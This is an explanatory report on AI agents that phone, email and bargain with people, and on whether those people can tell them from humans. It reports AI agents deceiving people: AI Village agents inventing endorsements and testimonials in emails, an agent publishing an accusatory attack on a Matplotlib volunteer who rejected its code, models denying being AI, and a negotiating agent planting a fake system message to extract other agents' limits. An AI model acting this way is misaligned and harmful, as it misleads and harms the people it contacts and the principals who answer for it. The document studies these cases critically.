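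Some participants had doubts. One asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed the denial. Asking rarely works against an agent instructed to deny being an AI. Gressel and colleagues put five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to models from three companies, 20 times each, and none admitted to being an AI. Many people wouldn't ask directly anyway. In *RealityTest* (2026), British government researchers described ambiguous conversations to 784 people and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Only 31% of the replies included a direct question about it.

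When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret what they saw once they know the outcome. That can explain why the participants felt the signs had been obvious, but not why so many were right, when guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. They must have had useful clues before the reveal but made little use of them until they had a reason to, roughly as truth-default theory predicts. The result also suggests that a week gives people much more evidence than the 15 minutes that Jones and Bergen allowed, although the busy human partners may have been easy to recognise as human.

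### Real people who pass for machines

People also mistake other people for AI. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, judges did so in more than a quarter of their judgments about real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier and simpler test, with one partner at a time, in which interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and actual humans only 67% of the time.

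People also mistake humans for AI outside experiments. *RealityTest* includes a collection of Reddit threads, among them one about call-centre workers who are tired of callers mistaking them for AI and another from someone whose dating match decided they were a bot and stopped replying.

False suspicion does more damage when AI callers are rare. If a garage gets 100 calls, ten of them from AI agents, and the mechanic is as good at telling the difference as the participants in the text experiment, she will suspect about three of the agents and 25 of the people. If she is instead as good as Li and colleagues' listeners were with English speakers and voice systems from 2025, she will suspect seven to nine of the agents and about 12 of the people. More than half of her suspicions will still be wrong, so if she hangs up whenever a caller sounds artificial, she will turn away more human customers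 than AI agents.

As with lies, extra suspicion leads people to catch more AI agents but also to reject more humans. With a d′ of 0.117, someone wary enough to catch 90% of AI agents would also reject about 88% of people. A recipient can only do better by finding evidence that distinguishes the two, and most of the cues people naturally rely on don't.

### From the laboratory to the telephone

People who answer a real call may do even worse than these experiments suggest. Yan and colleagues' participants weren't expecting an AI during the conversation, but a form afterward asked them whether each teammate was one. A busy mechanic answering the phone gets less prompting than that, and she is thinking about her work.

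Many people have become wary of unexpected calls. In the *RealityTest* survey of 503 British adults, 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, nearly always in customer service. It isn't clear how much this wariness helps. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which warning people that they might hear a fake affected how well they recognised one. But Erscoi and Kinnunen varied what they told listeners and found no overall effect, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators made mistakes even though they knew they might be talking to an AI.

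Experience with AI may help people more when they judge voices than when they judge text. In Li and colleagues' study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and those least familiar were right 64.2% of the time. Neither of the large text experiments found a similar advantage.

Outside the laboratory, people who get a call can also check facts, for instance by asking about the car's last service. This works whether or not the caller sounds human, but it is better at exposing a lie about who is calling than at exposing an AI, since an honest agent calling for a real customer could answer correctly.

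Email resembles the experiments less than phone calls do. An email is usually a single message, with no live exchange in which an agent might slip up, and many people, including scammers, now use AI to write their own. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations, all of whom said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate messages, polish them or draft replies. Recipients of such a message could be right to conclude either that an AI wrote it or that a person was at the other end.

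## How do AI callers and emailers benefit from being taken for people?

When people mistake an AI agent for a person, they treat it with the patience and goodwill they would show a person. A mechanic is less likely to hang up on it, and a writer is more likely to finish reading its complimentary email. The best-known AI callers now give up this advantage by saying that they are AI, and they depend instead on the mechanic's belief that a real customer is behind the call.

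In May 2018, Google showed that a machine could pass for a customer by playing recordings of its new calling system, Duplex, phoning local businesses. The World Economic Forum's *Google's AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018) includes a transcript of one call in which Duplex tried to book a table for four. It said "uh" before giving the date, and when the hostess explained that the restaurant wasn't busy and they could just come, it answered "Oooh, I gotcha". It didn't tell her it was a machine. The "ums" and pauses covered the time the system needed to produce an answer, but they also gave her good reason to think she was talking to a person.

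Google soon changed this. At a later demonstration for Digital Trends, the caller began by identifying itself and saying that it was recording. Fortune (2019) reported that businesses could opt out, and that Google was withholding the service from seven states while it dealt with local laws. Duplex later completed more than a million bookings, according to Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, so many restaurants and salons must have been willing to take one from a machine.

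### How a voice agent works and what it costs

A voice agent usually combines several programs. Dialling software places the call. Speech recognition turns the mechanic's words into text, a language model with the customer's instructions writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The system also has to detect when she has finished speaking, so most AI voices wait for her to stop and then pause before answering.

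People could still recognise most of the 2025 systems by the rhythm of their speech, but that clue may not last. In October 2026 Block, the company behind Cash App, demonstrated a voice model called Dessa that listens and talks at the same time. Stone (2026), in *AI Voices Now Talk Like People*, reports that Dessa can laugh, interrupt and say "mm-hm" while a person is speaking. Block had not yet released it to the public.

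Language models have also made new kinds of calls much easier to automate. Google used to train a separate dialogue model for each kind (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*). Its Gemini 4 models now run the whole system, and a user can describe almost any errand in ordinary words. Google Research announced the change in November 2026 in *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*. The task feature that includes these calls is free in six countries, including India and Japan (Rosenberg, 2026, *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*).

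The cost of an AI call is harder to establish. Three minutes of a human caller's time costs about 36 cents at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and the employer also pays for time spent waiting for an answer or on hold. Google charges neither the customer nor the business for its calls to local businesses, so those calls have no price to compare with the human caller's wage. Google presumably thinks the benefit to its search business is worth what the calls cost it.

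Automated calling mainly saves the customer time. Phoning ten garages for three minutes each would take her half an hour, so she has good reason to phone only two or three. Filling in Google's form takes her a minute or two, however many garages Google calls. The ten garages still spend half an hour between them answering.

### Bookings and prices

Google's current calls hardly rely on people assuming the caller is human. Faisal reports that the caller identifies itself as automated. In Tom's Guide's *I couldn't find a Labubu toy anywhere*, a tester who had Google phone shops to find the toy found that the caller introduced itself clearly.

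When an AI agent calls to book a table, the restaurant accepts the booking on good faith that somebody will turn up. Before the call, the customer approves instructions that determine whether the agent may accept half past seven instead of seven. But the agent can't give a card number or pay a deposit, according to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026). A restaurant that is tired of no-shows can therefore ask for a deposit, which the customer then has to handle personally.

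A garage that quotes a price to Google's AI caller learns less about the customer than it would if the customer called. Symes (2025) notes in *Google's AI Is Calling* that the AI won't give out a name or contact details when it asks about prices. Google is easy to find and complain to, but a competitor could use the same feature to collect the garage's prices, and the garage would have no way of knowing.

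Google also phones businesses without a customer having asked, to check their opening hours and whether popular items are in stock. A shop assistant who goes to look at the shelf probably thinks the caller might come in and buy something. If so, the call relies on a mistaken assumption, but this is a mild case because the shop benefits from an accurate listing.

Google says it limits repeat calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night. Unlike most fraudsters, it will want the same businesses to answer future calls, which gives it a reason for restraint.

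There is no good public count of these calls. The most detailed figures come from Invoca, a company that tracks phone calls for businesses and published Symes's analysis. On its platform, price enquiries from Google's AI were negligible from their launch in July 2025 until September. They rose 162% in October and a further 324% in November, to about eleven times their September level. But Invoca didn't publish the number of calls, and growth from such a low base doesn't show that AI callers had become common.

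In the same analysis, businesses left 26% of the calls from Google's AI unanswered, and 49% of the answered calls produced no price, so only about 38% of all the calls got a quote. Much of this had nothing to do with AI. Plumbers and pest controllers often told the caller that they would need to visit before giving an estimate. Some businesses had AI receptionists that asked for the caller's name before quoting, and the call failed because Google's AI wouldn't give one.

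Symes advises businesses to train staff to recognise AI calls and give their lowest possible price, because nobody is on the line to persuade. That is sensible, but it means an AI caller that announces itself may lose the help staff give to people. A mechanic might tell a human customer that his brake pads probably have another year in them, or fit him in on Thursday because he sounds worried. She has little reason to do either for a machine collecting ten quotes.

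### Sales, debts and fraud

Sales calls are different because the recipient hasn't asked for them and the seller needs to keep the recipient talking. Many people find it awkward to hang up on someone friendly, and an AI voice can benefit from that awkwardness only while they think it is a person they could offend. Görander's *Businesses are embracing AI in calls, and so are scammers* describes the growing use of AI callers by both companies and criminals. She wrote it for Sinch, which has an interest in the trend because it sells communications services to businesses.

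In debt collection, the debt may be real and the collector easy to identify, so consumers can be right to assume accountability and good faith but still mistake the caller for a human. Torkildson (2026) writes in *The Debt Collector's AI Voice Agent* that the friendly voice on a collection call is often synthetic, though most consumers take it for a person's. Someone who thinks they are talking to a person may explain an illness in the hope of sympathy, or promise to pay by Friday and feel ashamed of breaking the promise. Collectors plausibly gain from this, but it is unclear how often they use AI voices or how much more they collect as a result.

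Fraudsters usually need their victims to make all three assumptions. A caller who poses as a bank's security department wants the victim to believe that she is talking to an employee, that the bank stands behind him and that he is trying to protect her savings. Copying the voice of a victim's grandson instead exploits trust in a particular person, so it works even on someone who would never believe a stranger.

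AI seems to be making such operations easier to start. In July 2026, the security company Human Security warned that AI was dramatically lowering the barriers to running scam "phone farms", banks of phones that one operator controls together (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*). However, Human Security sells protection against fraud, and we can't tell from lower barriers how many people have started phone farms.

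The closest thing to a count comes from the FBI, which, according to Stone, received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. These complaints cover far more than phone calls. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) mentions fake video endorsements and convincing written messages as well as cloned voices. The figures also depend on victims knowing whether AI was involved. People are poor at recognising it, so some victims will have mistaken AI for a human or a human for AI. Görander's article puts American losses to phone fraud in early 2026 at $665 million, but that figure isn't limited to fraud involving AI.

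Robocalls are automatically dialled calls with a recorded or artificial voice. Counts of them generally don't separate fixed recordings from agents that can hold a conversation, so they don't show how AI callers benefit from being taken for people.

### Three hundred emails from the AI Village

Email is easier to automate than phone calls because an agent doesn't need a voice or good timing. One agent sent six emails within a minute to the blogger behind AI Weirdness.

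The best-documented case of emailing agents comes from the AI Village, a public experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Sage gives several AI models a computer each, internet access, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them a goal such as raising money for charity. Its staff avoid intervening and usually send only one to four steering messages a week, according to the AI Village blog.

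The goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" began on 20 October 2025, according to AI Digest, the project's website. Claude Opus 4.1, one of several Anthropic models taking part, built a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and the Claude agents began emailing charities to promote it. For their next goal, creating a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that they tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained false statements, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

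One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents separately and turned both down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool, and it told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof". In later emails, one agent wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and another wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the supposed endorsement and an accurate record of the refusal it had received.

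The emails about the puzzle game also came to include false claims, though no such misunderstanding prompted them. The agents were usually accurate at first but began making things up after five or ten emails. They invented testimonials, player numbers, and teachers who used the game as a classroom warm-up. Sonnet 4.5 told the host of a games channel that it had followed the channel "for years". But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, and all were truthful.

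Tekofsky found no case in which an agent's written reasoning stated an intention to lie, but in one case an agent wrote that some invented figures were there "to demonstrate relevance". It is debatable whether that amounts to bad faith, but the email would have misled a charity worker either way. People tend to believe a named endorsement because most senders would be afraid of being caught inventing one. The remark about the channel depends more directly on the recipient imagining a human fan. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, describes similar problems in which agents repeatedly misrepresented what people had intended and who had authority over what.

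### An honest letter to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct what followed. Claude Opus 4.5 had already sent thank-you letters to two well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. It then chose Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and found his address in a public record of his code. About six minutes later, it had sent him several paragraphs praising his work.

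This email was open about its origin. The sender's name was the model's, the signature gave the project's web address, and a notice at the end stated that Pike was interacting with an AI system. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

Nobody had deceived Pike, and Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, was probably right that the emails wasted very little of his time. Pike's post complained about the money and resources that the AI industry consumes and about its effects on society. Someone with those views might have resented any message from an AI.

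That doesn't fully explain why being thanked should be so galling. A letter of thanks is worth having because somebody was grateful enough to write it. Nobody was in this case, and the notice at the end of the letter, though truthful, couldn't change that. Sage's staff had asked for kindness in general, a model had picked the recipient, and no person had chosen to thank Pike or read the letter before it went out. Monperrus's point about Alice's email applies in an extreme form, because people assume that somebody decided to send a message, and nobody had decided to send this one.

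Willison also thought the real problem was that Sage's agents were writing to strangers without any human review, and that Sage was wrong to worry mainly about factual errors. He believed a person should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time. The signature named the AI that had written the letter but did not make clear who was responsible, and he criticised it because some people who saw it blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

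Sage responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have done this when the agents first began writing to charities. Willison first thought Sage should just take away their email accounts, but he realised that agents with free use of a computer could open new ones.

Pike's case isn't a clear example of using up trust, since he had no mistaken belief for the sender to exploit. It may still harm the next sincere admirer if he now reads admiring letters from strangers more coldly, though there is no evidence that he does.

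### Pitches that look personal

The novelist Robin Sloan gets emails that do rely on a mistake. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) reported a sharp increase in these messages. He thinks people are asking an AI to find 500 writers and video-makers, write each a customised email and send it from the user's own account. The emails promote a new app, a publication or a hobby project and connect it to the recipient's work, often to obscure parts of it.

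The sender in these cases is a real person with a real project, and Sloan could easily write back. But the email gives the false impression that this person has read his books. If reading up on each recipient and writing a letter took ten minutes, 500 letters would take 83 hours, so hardly anyone would write that many. A recipient could therefore reasonably take a detailed letter as a sign that the writer had singled her out. With an AI agent, the sender spends a few minutes on all 500 emails, while recipients who each spend 30 seconds reading one lose more than four hours in total.

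Sloan says such messages "pee in the pool" of internet communication, making it harder for people to send sincere emails about their work. Galdin and Silbert measured this effect among job applicants, whose careful letters lost much of their value once anyone could produce one. Sloan's evidence is much weaker, because it is his impression of his own inbox and he infers the use of AI from the style of the emails. The increase is easy to believe, but no one has counted how many of these pitches people receive or how many sincere ones they now ignore.

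He does not object to unsolicited email in itself, but he asks senders to be either sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal, which would allow an ordinary mass announcement. A recipient who sees that an email went to 500 people can decide in a second whether to read it, and she is not misled about the sender's interest in her.

### An accusation with nobody behind it

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a contribution from an account named MJ Rathbun, which turned out to be an AI agent. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and the volunteers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog, naming him and accusing him of prejudice.

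In his series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog. This is a rough impression, not a survey. It isn't surprising that some readers believed the attack. When a person publicly accuses a named volunteer of prejudice, readers can assume that the accuser has something to lose if the accusation proves false. The agent had no such stake, because its owner could close the account and open another the next day.

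Shambaugh already knew that the author was an AI, so the assumption that failed was that someone would answer for what it wrote. Nobody claimed the agent for six days. He contrasted this with the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using AI-fabricated quotations attributed to him. Ars Technica admitted the error and its reporter apologised. Reputation worked as it should in that case because the more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame.

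The agent's activity suggests that no one was supervising it closely. According to Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Its operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand, and that most of their messages to the agent were a few words long, such as "respond how you want". They had also switched between AI models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

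The operator published the instructions that defined the agent's personality. They called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how tame they were, since none told the agent to attack anyone. On The Shamblog, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an AI.

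Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether someone ordered the attack or just left the program running unattended, because in both cases somebody now has an easy way to attack strangers that is very hard to trace. The difference does affect how much blame the operator deserves, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to pay attention. But either way, Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a correction while the story was spreading. His prediction that thousands more people will face the same treatment goes well beyond what one case can support.

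### How many agents announce themselves?

The agents that wrote to Pike and attacked Shambaugh had both disclosed that they were AI. Many commercial products come with no clear commitment to do so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used or commercially important agents, including chat assistants, agents that operate a web browser and tools for automating office work. It found no documented default for 21 of them on telling users or other people that they were dealing with an AI.

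Staufer and colleagues conclude from this that most agents don't disclose their nature by default, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 may disclose in practice even though their makers haven't documented it. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments.

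Six of the 30 products look to websites much like an ordinary person's browser, and one company advertises that its agent browses "like a human". An agent that works inside somebody's own browser will naturally look like that person, so the resemblance isn't always a disguise. But a website with different rules for human and automated visitors can't easily apply either set if it can't tell them apart. Seven of the products publish stable details that let a website recognise them.

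The Index covers only general-purpose agents, so it is a poor guide to specialised sales or debt-collection callers, though its findings about business software may be more relevant. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave it to the businesses using those tools to tell people they are dealing with an AI, and those businesses may benefit when the people they contact don't ask.

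## What changes when an AI agent negotiates?

A garage can answer a stranger's question about prices in a couple of minutes. Bargaining takes more trust, because each side has to reveal something or give something up before knowing what the other will do. Strangers manage it by relying on a few unwritten conventions, which an AI agent can undermine without lying.

Suppose a tiler asks $2,600 to retile a bathroom and the customer offers $2,200. The tiler assumes he will pay that if she accepts. If she comes down to $2,500, she expects him to come up a little. When he mentions that someone else quoted $2,300, she gives this some weight, because if he were caught making it up, he would be embarrassed and might lose his tiler. Both of them have other things to do that evening, so they will probably settle soon, near $2,400.

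### Haggling without getting tired

Limited time matters because whoever can wait longer usually gets more. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, take as their benchmark a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which is worth less to each of them after every rejected offer. If they know each other's situation, they agree at once, and the person who proposes first gets

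share = (1 − other's patience) / (1 − own patience × other's patience)

Patience here means the fraction of the money's value that someone keeps after each further round of bargaining. If the tiler and the customer each keep 90%, the tiler, proposing first, gets 53% of the gain from the deal. If the customer's figure rises to 99% because an agent haggles for him, the tiler's share falls to 9%.

Impatient people do better in real bargaining than this suggests. Experiments going back to 1989 suggest that people turn down offers they consider unfair, even when accepting would pay them more. The agent removes only part of the customer's impatience, since he is still waiting for his tiles. But it spares him the tedium of haggling, which is often why people settle.

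Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, point out that fatigue and hostility affect agents less than people, that an agent carries nothing over from one negotiation to the next, and that thousands of agents can bargain in parallel. They present these as advantages for researchers, who can run experiments in hours instead of months. The same properties are less welcome to a tiler bargaining with a customer's agent. Her irritation at a ridiculous offer may have no effect on the next one, and the agent may be negotiating with every other tiler in town at the same time.

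Agents don't always return concessions. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reproduces a negotiation in which a buyer running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini offered $350. The seller, a Google model, asked for $375, and the buyer then lowered its offer. A human seller would probably have given up at that point, but the Google model still agreed to a deal later.

AI agents differ from human negotiators more in the consequences of lying than in how often they lie. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measured how often negotiators invented a fallback, such as a rival offer that didn't exist. OpenAI's o4-mini did so 7% of the time and humans 3%. If a customer lies to a tiler, the town's plumber may have heard about it by next year. An agent has no reputation in the town, so its lie does the customer no harm unless the tiler can trace the agent back to him.

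### Two hundred quotes for one bathroom

Cheap agents put the most strain on the convention that people who ask for a price are seriously considering paying it. The following invented figures show how.

Suppose quotes for the bathroom are spread evenly between $2,000 and $3,000. If the customer asks n tilers, the lowest quote will on average be

2,000 + 1,000 / (n + 1)

Dealing with each tiler takes the customer half an hour, which he values at $20, and each tiler spends $30 worth of working time preparing a quote. A seventh quote could be expected to lower his price by only about $18, so he stops at six and expects to pay $2,143. An AI agent that can send the photographs and measurements to another tiler for a cent has reason to request more than 300 quotes.

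Suppose the agent stops at 200 tilers. The customer now expects to pay $2,005, which saves him $138 on the tiling. He also saves $118 on asking for quotes, so he is $256 better off. The 194 extra tilers have spent a total of $5,820 on quotes.

Tilers have to recover the cost of quoting from the jobs they win. If each customer asks six tilers for a quote, a tiler spends an average of $180 on quotes for every job she wins. If each customer asks 200, she spends $6,000, about three times what the customer will pay. If a job leaves her $600 after her other costs, she should ignore anyone who has asked more than 20 tilers. But she can't see how many tilers a customer has asked, so she has to go by what customers usually do, and someone who asked only three may get no answer.

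The customer hasn't lied. He wants the bathroom done and will hire whoever is cheapest, so every tiler has a tiny chance of getting the job. Tilers could respond by charging for quotes or publishing rough prices. They could also use their own agents, which would solve most of the problem when photographs are enough for a quote, since 200 quotes at a cent each cost only $2. Agents won't help if somebody has to come and look under the floor.

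Large companies already use automation to bargain with more suppliers than their staff could handle. Walmart, for example, has automated some of its contract negotiations (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation spreads systematic errors across many contracts as easily as gains. Still, Walmart's suppliers know whom they are dealing with and can expect to deal with the company again, so they have much less to fear than the tilers.

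### People bargaining with agents

Few experiments have put a person opposite an AI bargainer. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, participants played ten rounds of bargaining over how to divide 100 points. In each round, the two sides had up to three offers to reach an agreement, and they lost value with each delay. Some played against each other and some against an agent built on a GPT model. In a third version, the agent's earnings could go to another participant.

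People offered the agent less than they offered other people. But when someone else might receive the agent's earnings, they were more willing to accept its unfair offers and reached agreement sooner. An agent's owner therefore has a reason to have it mention the person it is bargaining for, and perhaps to lie about who that is. For example, an agent working for a landlord with forty flats could claim to represent a young couple expecting a baby.

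Fu and colleagues also describe a supply-chain experiment by Chen and Huang, in which people playing retailers bargained with AI suppliers. Most results resembled those of bargaining between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers.

### Agents bargaining with agents

In the largest experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI agents, which did all the bargaining. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The whole competition included 180,098 negotiations. An AI model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

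Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. When negotiations ended in a deal, dominant agents gained more, while warm agents earned fewer points in the rental and job negotiations. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

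This is mildly encouraging, because these were one-off negotiations, so an unpleasant agent didn't risk losing future deals. But an agent can be both warm and greedy. "Therapist 2.0", another successful entry, was instructed to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. A person might well take such sympathy as a sign that the other side would accept a fair split.

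It isn't clear how far the results apply to people. Vaccaro and colleagues think they do, partly because AI ratings of how satisfying a negotiation was correlated with human ratings at 0.576. That correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in the human ratings, and it concerns how people judge a negotiation, not how they bargain. The entrants also chose their own instructions, so the warm agents may have had better instructions in other ways.

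Some tactics that work on AI agents clearly wouldn't work on people. One of the agents that claimed the most value sent its opponents what looked like a system message. The message asked them to list their offers, from opening to final, and said that the agent wouldn't see the answer. Many complied. A tiler would not be fooled by this, but a customer who sends an agent to bargain with her risks having it reveal the most he would pay.

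Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to showing how agents bargain over real goods on people's behalf. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to trade with and could not consult anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

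Anthropic also ran three versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of these, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

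The employees didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Nobody lost money by having the weaker model, because those deals were hypothetical, and colleagues selling their unwanted belongings have little reason to cheat each other. The gaps could well be larger in a market of strangers.

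Even in this friendly setting, one agent made things up. While arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it explained a slow reply by saying that life had been busy since it moved into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person online. The other party was also an agent, so this did no harm, but a human dog owner would have taken it as information about the person she was about to meet.

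Agents can also make firm offers that their principals wouldn't have made. One bought an employee a snowboard he already owned. In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for participants after a five-minute chat with each. The agents correctly predicted which of two books a participant would prefer for 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent may still haggle sincerely for something its principal doesn't want.

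### Getting a lie without asking for one

People may also behave worse when an agent acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) by asking people to roll a die in private and report the number, which determined how much they earned. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, and about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

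The dial let people profit from a lie without having to state it. A customer who tells an agent to get the lowest price it can is giving a similar instruction. If the agent invents a rival quote, the customer hasn't asked it to and may never find out.

Participants who gave written instructions in the die-rolling task were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask another person. In a version about declaring income for tax, they were slightly more likely to ask the machine. But AI models carried out about 60–95% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out only roughly 25–40%, even though refusing cost them money.

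None of these experiments involved bargaining. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may refuse more often. The finding about the dial is more likely to last because it concerns people's willingness to give vague instructions when doing so pays. In another study, people choosing between agents based on past reports preferred the dishonest ones.

### Who answers for what an agent says?

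The law offers some protection against false statements. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could buy a full-price ticket to travel after a relative's death and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline's rules didn't allow this, and it refused the refund. It then argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812.

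That decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company that lets the public deal with its agent would be unwise to expect a different ruling. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. So Anthropic goes too far when it writes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet.

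Promises that the principal never authorised are harder to judge. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an AI agent running a shop in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its other stock. Courts are generally reluctant to enforce a bargain against someone who made a mistake when the other side knew about it, so a person who tricks an agent this way probably has a weak claim. A tiler would have a stronger claim if a customer's agent offered her a believable $2,400 after the customer had told it to stop at $2,200.

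Either way, she has to find the principal and decide the money is worth pursuing. No one will go to a tribunal over a $30 quote, and a customer who asked 200 tilers for a quote has made no false statement for her to complain about.

### What agents could do for weak bargainers

People who hate haggling may have the most to gain from agents. A customer too embarrassed to question a tiler's first price can have an agent ask for a lower one. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games in which an AI model could advise them, comment on their own moves or bargain in their place. According to a summary in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), they preferred the adviser, which left them in control, but did better when the model bargained for them.

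How much an agent helps depends on how well it negotiates. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most of the offers they received. In *LLM Rationalis?*, several models playing the seller revealed the lowest price they would take, against their instructions. Research described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* found that models differ widely in negotiating skill in markets where shoppers and merchants both use agents. If merchants can afford better models than their customers, agents could put weak bargainers at a greater disadvantage, and Project Deal suggests that the losers might not realise it.

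Agents may also make lies easier to prove. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A customer and a tiler who haggle in a driveway have only their memories to rely on afterwards, but an agent's messages can be kept and checked. The researchers' experiments also suggest that developers can make agents more honest. Models cheated much less when each request ended by explicitly forbidding them to misreport the die roll, though general reminders to be honest were less effective.

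*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* proposes a different role for an AI model, as a confidential intermediary between two people. Once they have reached a deal, the model can suggest a replacement, which takes effect only if both accept. Neither person therefore has to rely on the other's honesty to avoid a worse deal.

A customer's agent could repair some of the damage in the bathroom example by telling each tiler how many others it had asked. A tiler who knew she was one of five would have good reason to prepare a careful quote, and she could ignore a request that had gone to 200. Customers who ask only five tilers would gain from disclosing the number if tilers could check it, though customers who ask 200 would rather not admit it.

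## What did spam and robocalls do to trust in email and the telephone?

Spammers and robocallers could reach millions of strangers for almost nothing long before AI agents could. American email users told pollsters that spam had made them trust email less, but nearly all of them kept using it. By 2020, most Americans no longer answered calls from numbers they didn't recognise. Robocalls were only one reason, and people had begun turning callers away decades earlier.

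### Less trust, but no less email

In June 2003, FTC commissioner Orson Swindle warned Congress that spam was "about to kill the 'killer app' of the Internet". That month, the Pew Research Center surveyed American email users about how spam had affected them. *Spam* (Fallows, 2003) reported the results, and Pew asked again in 2004, 2005 and 2007.

| Share of email users who said spam had | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
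|---|---|---|---|---|
| made them less trusting of email | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| reduced their use of email | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |

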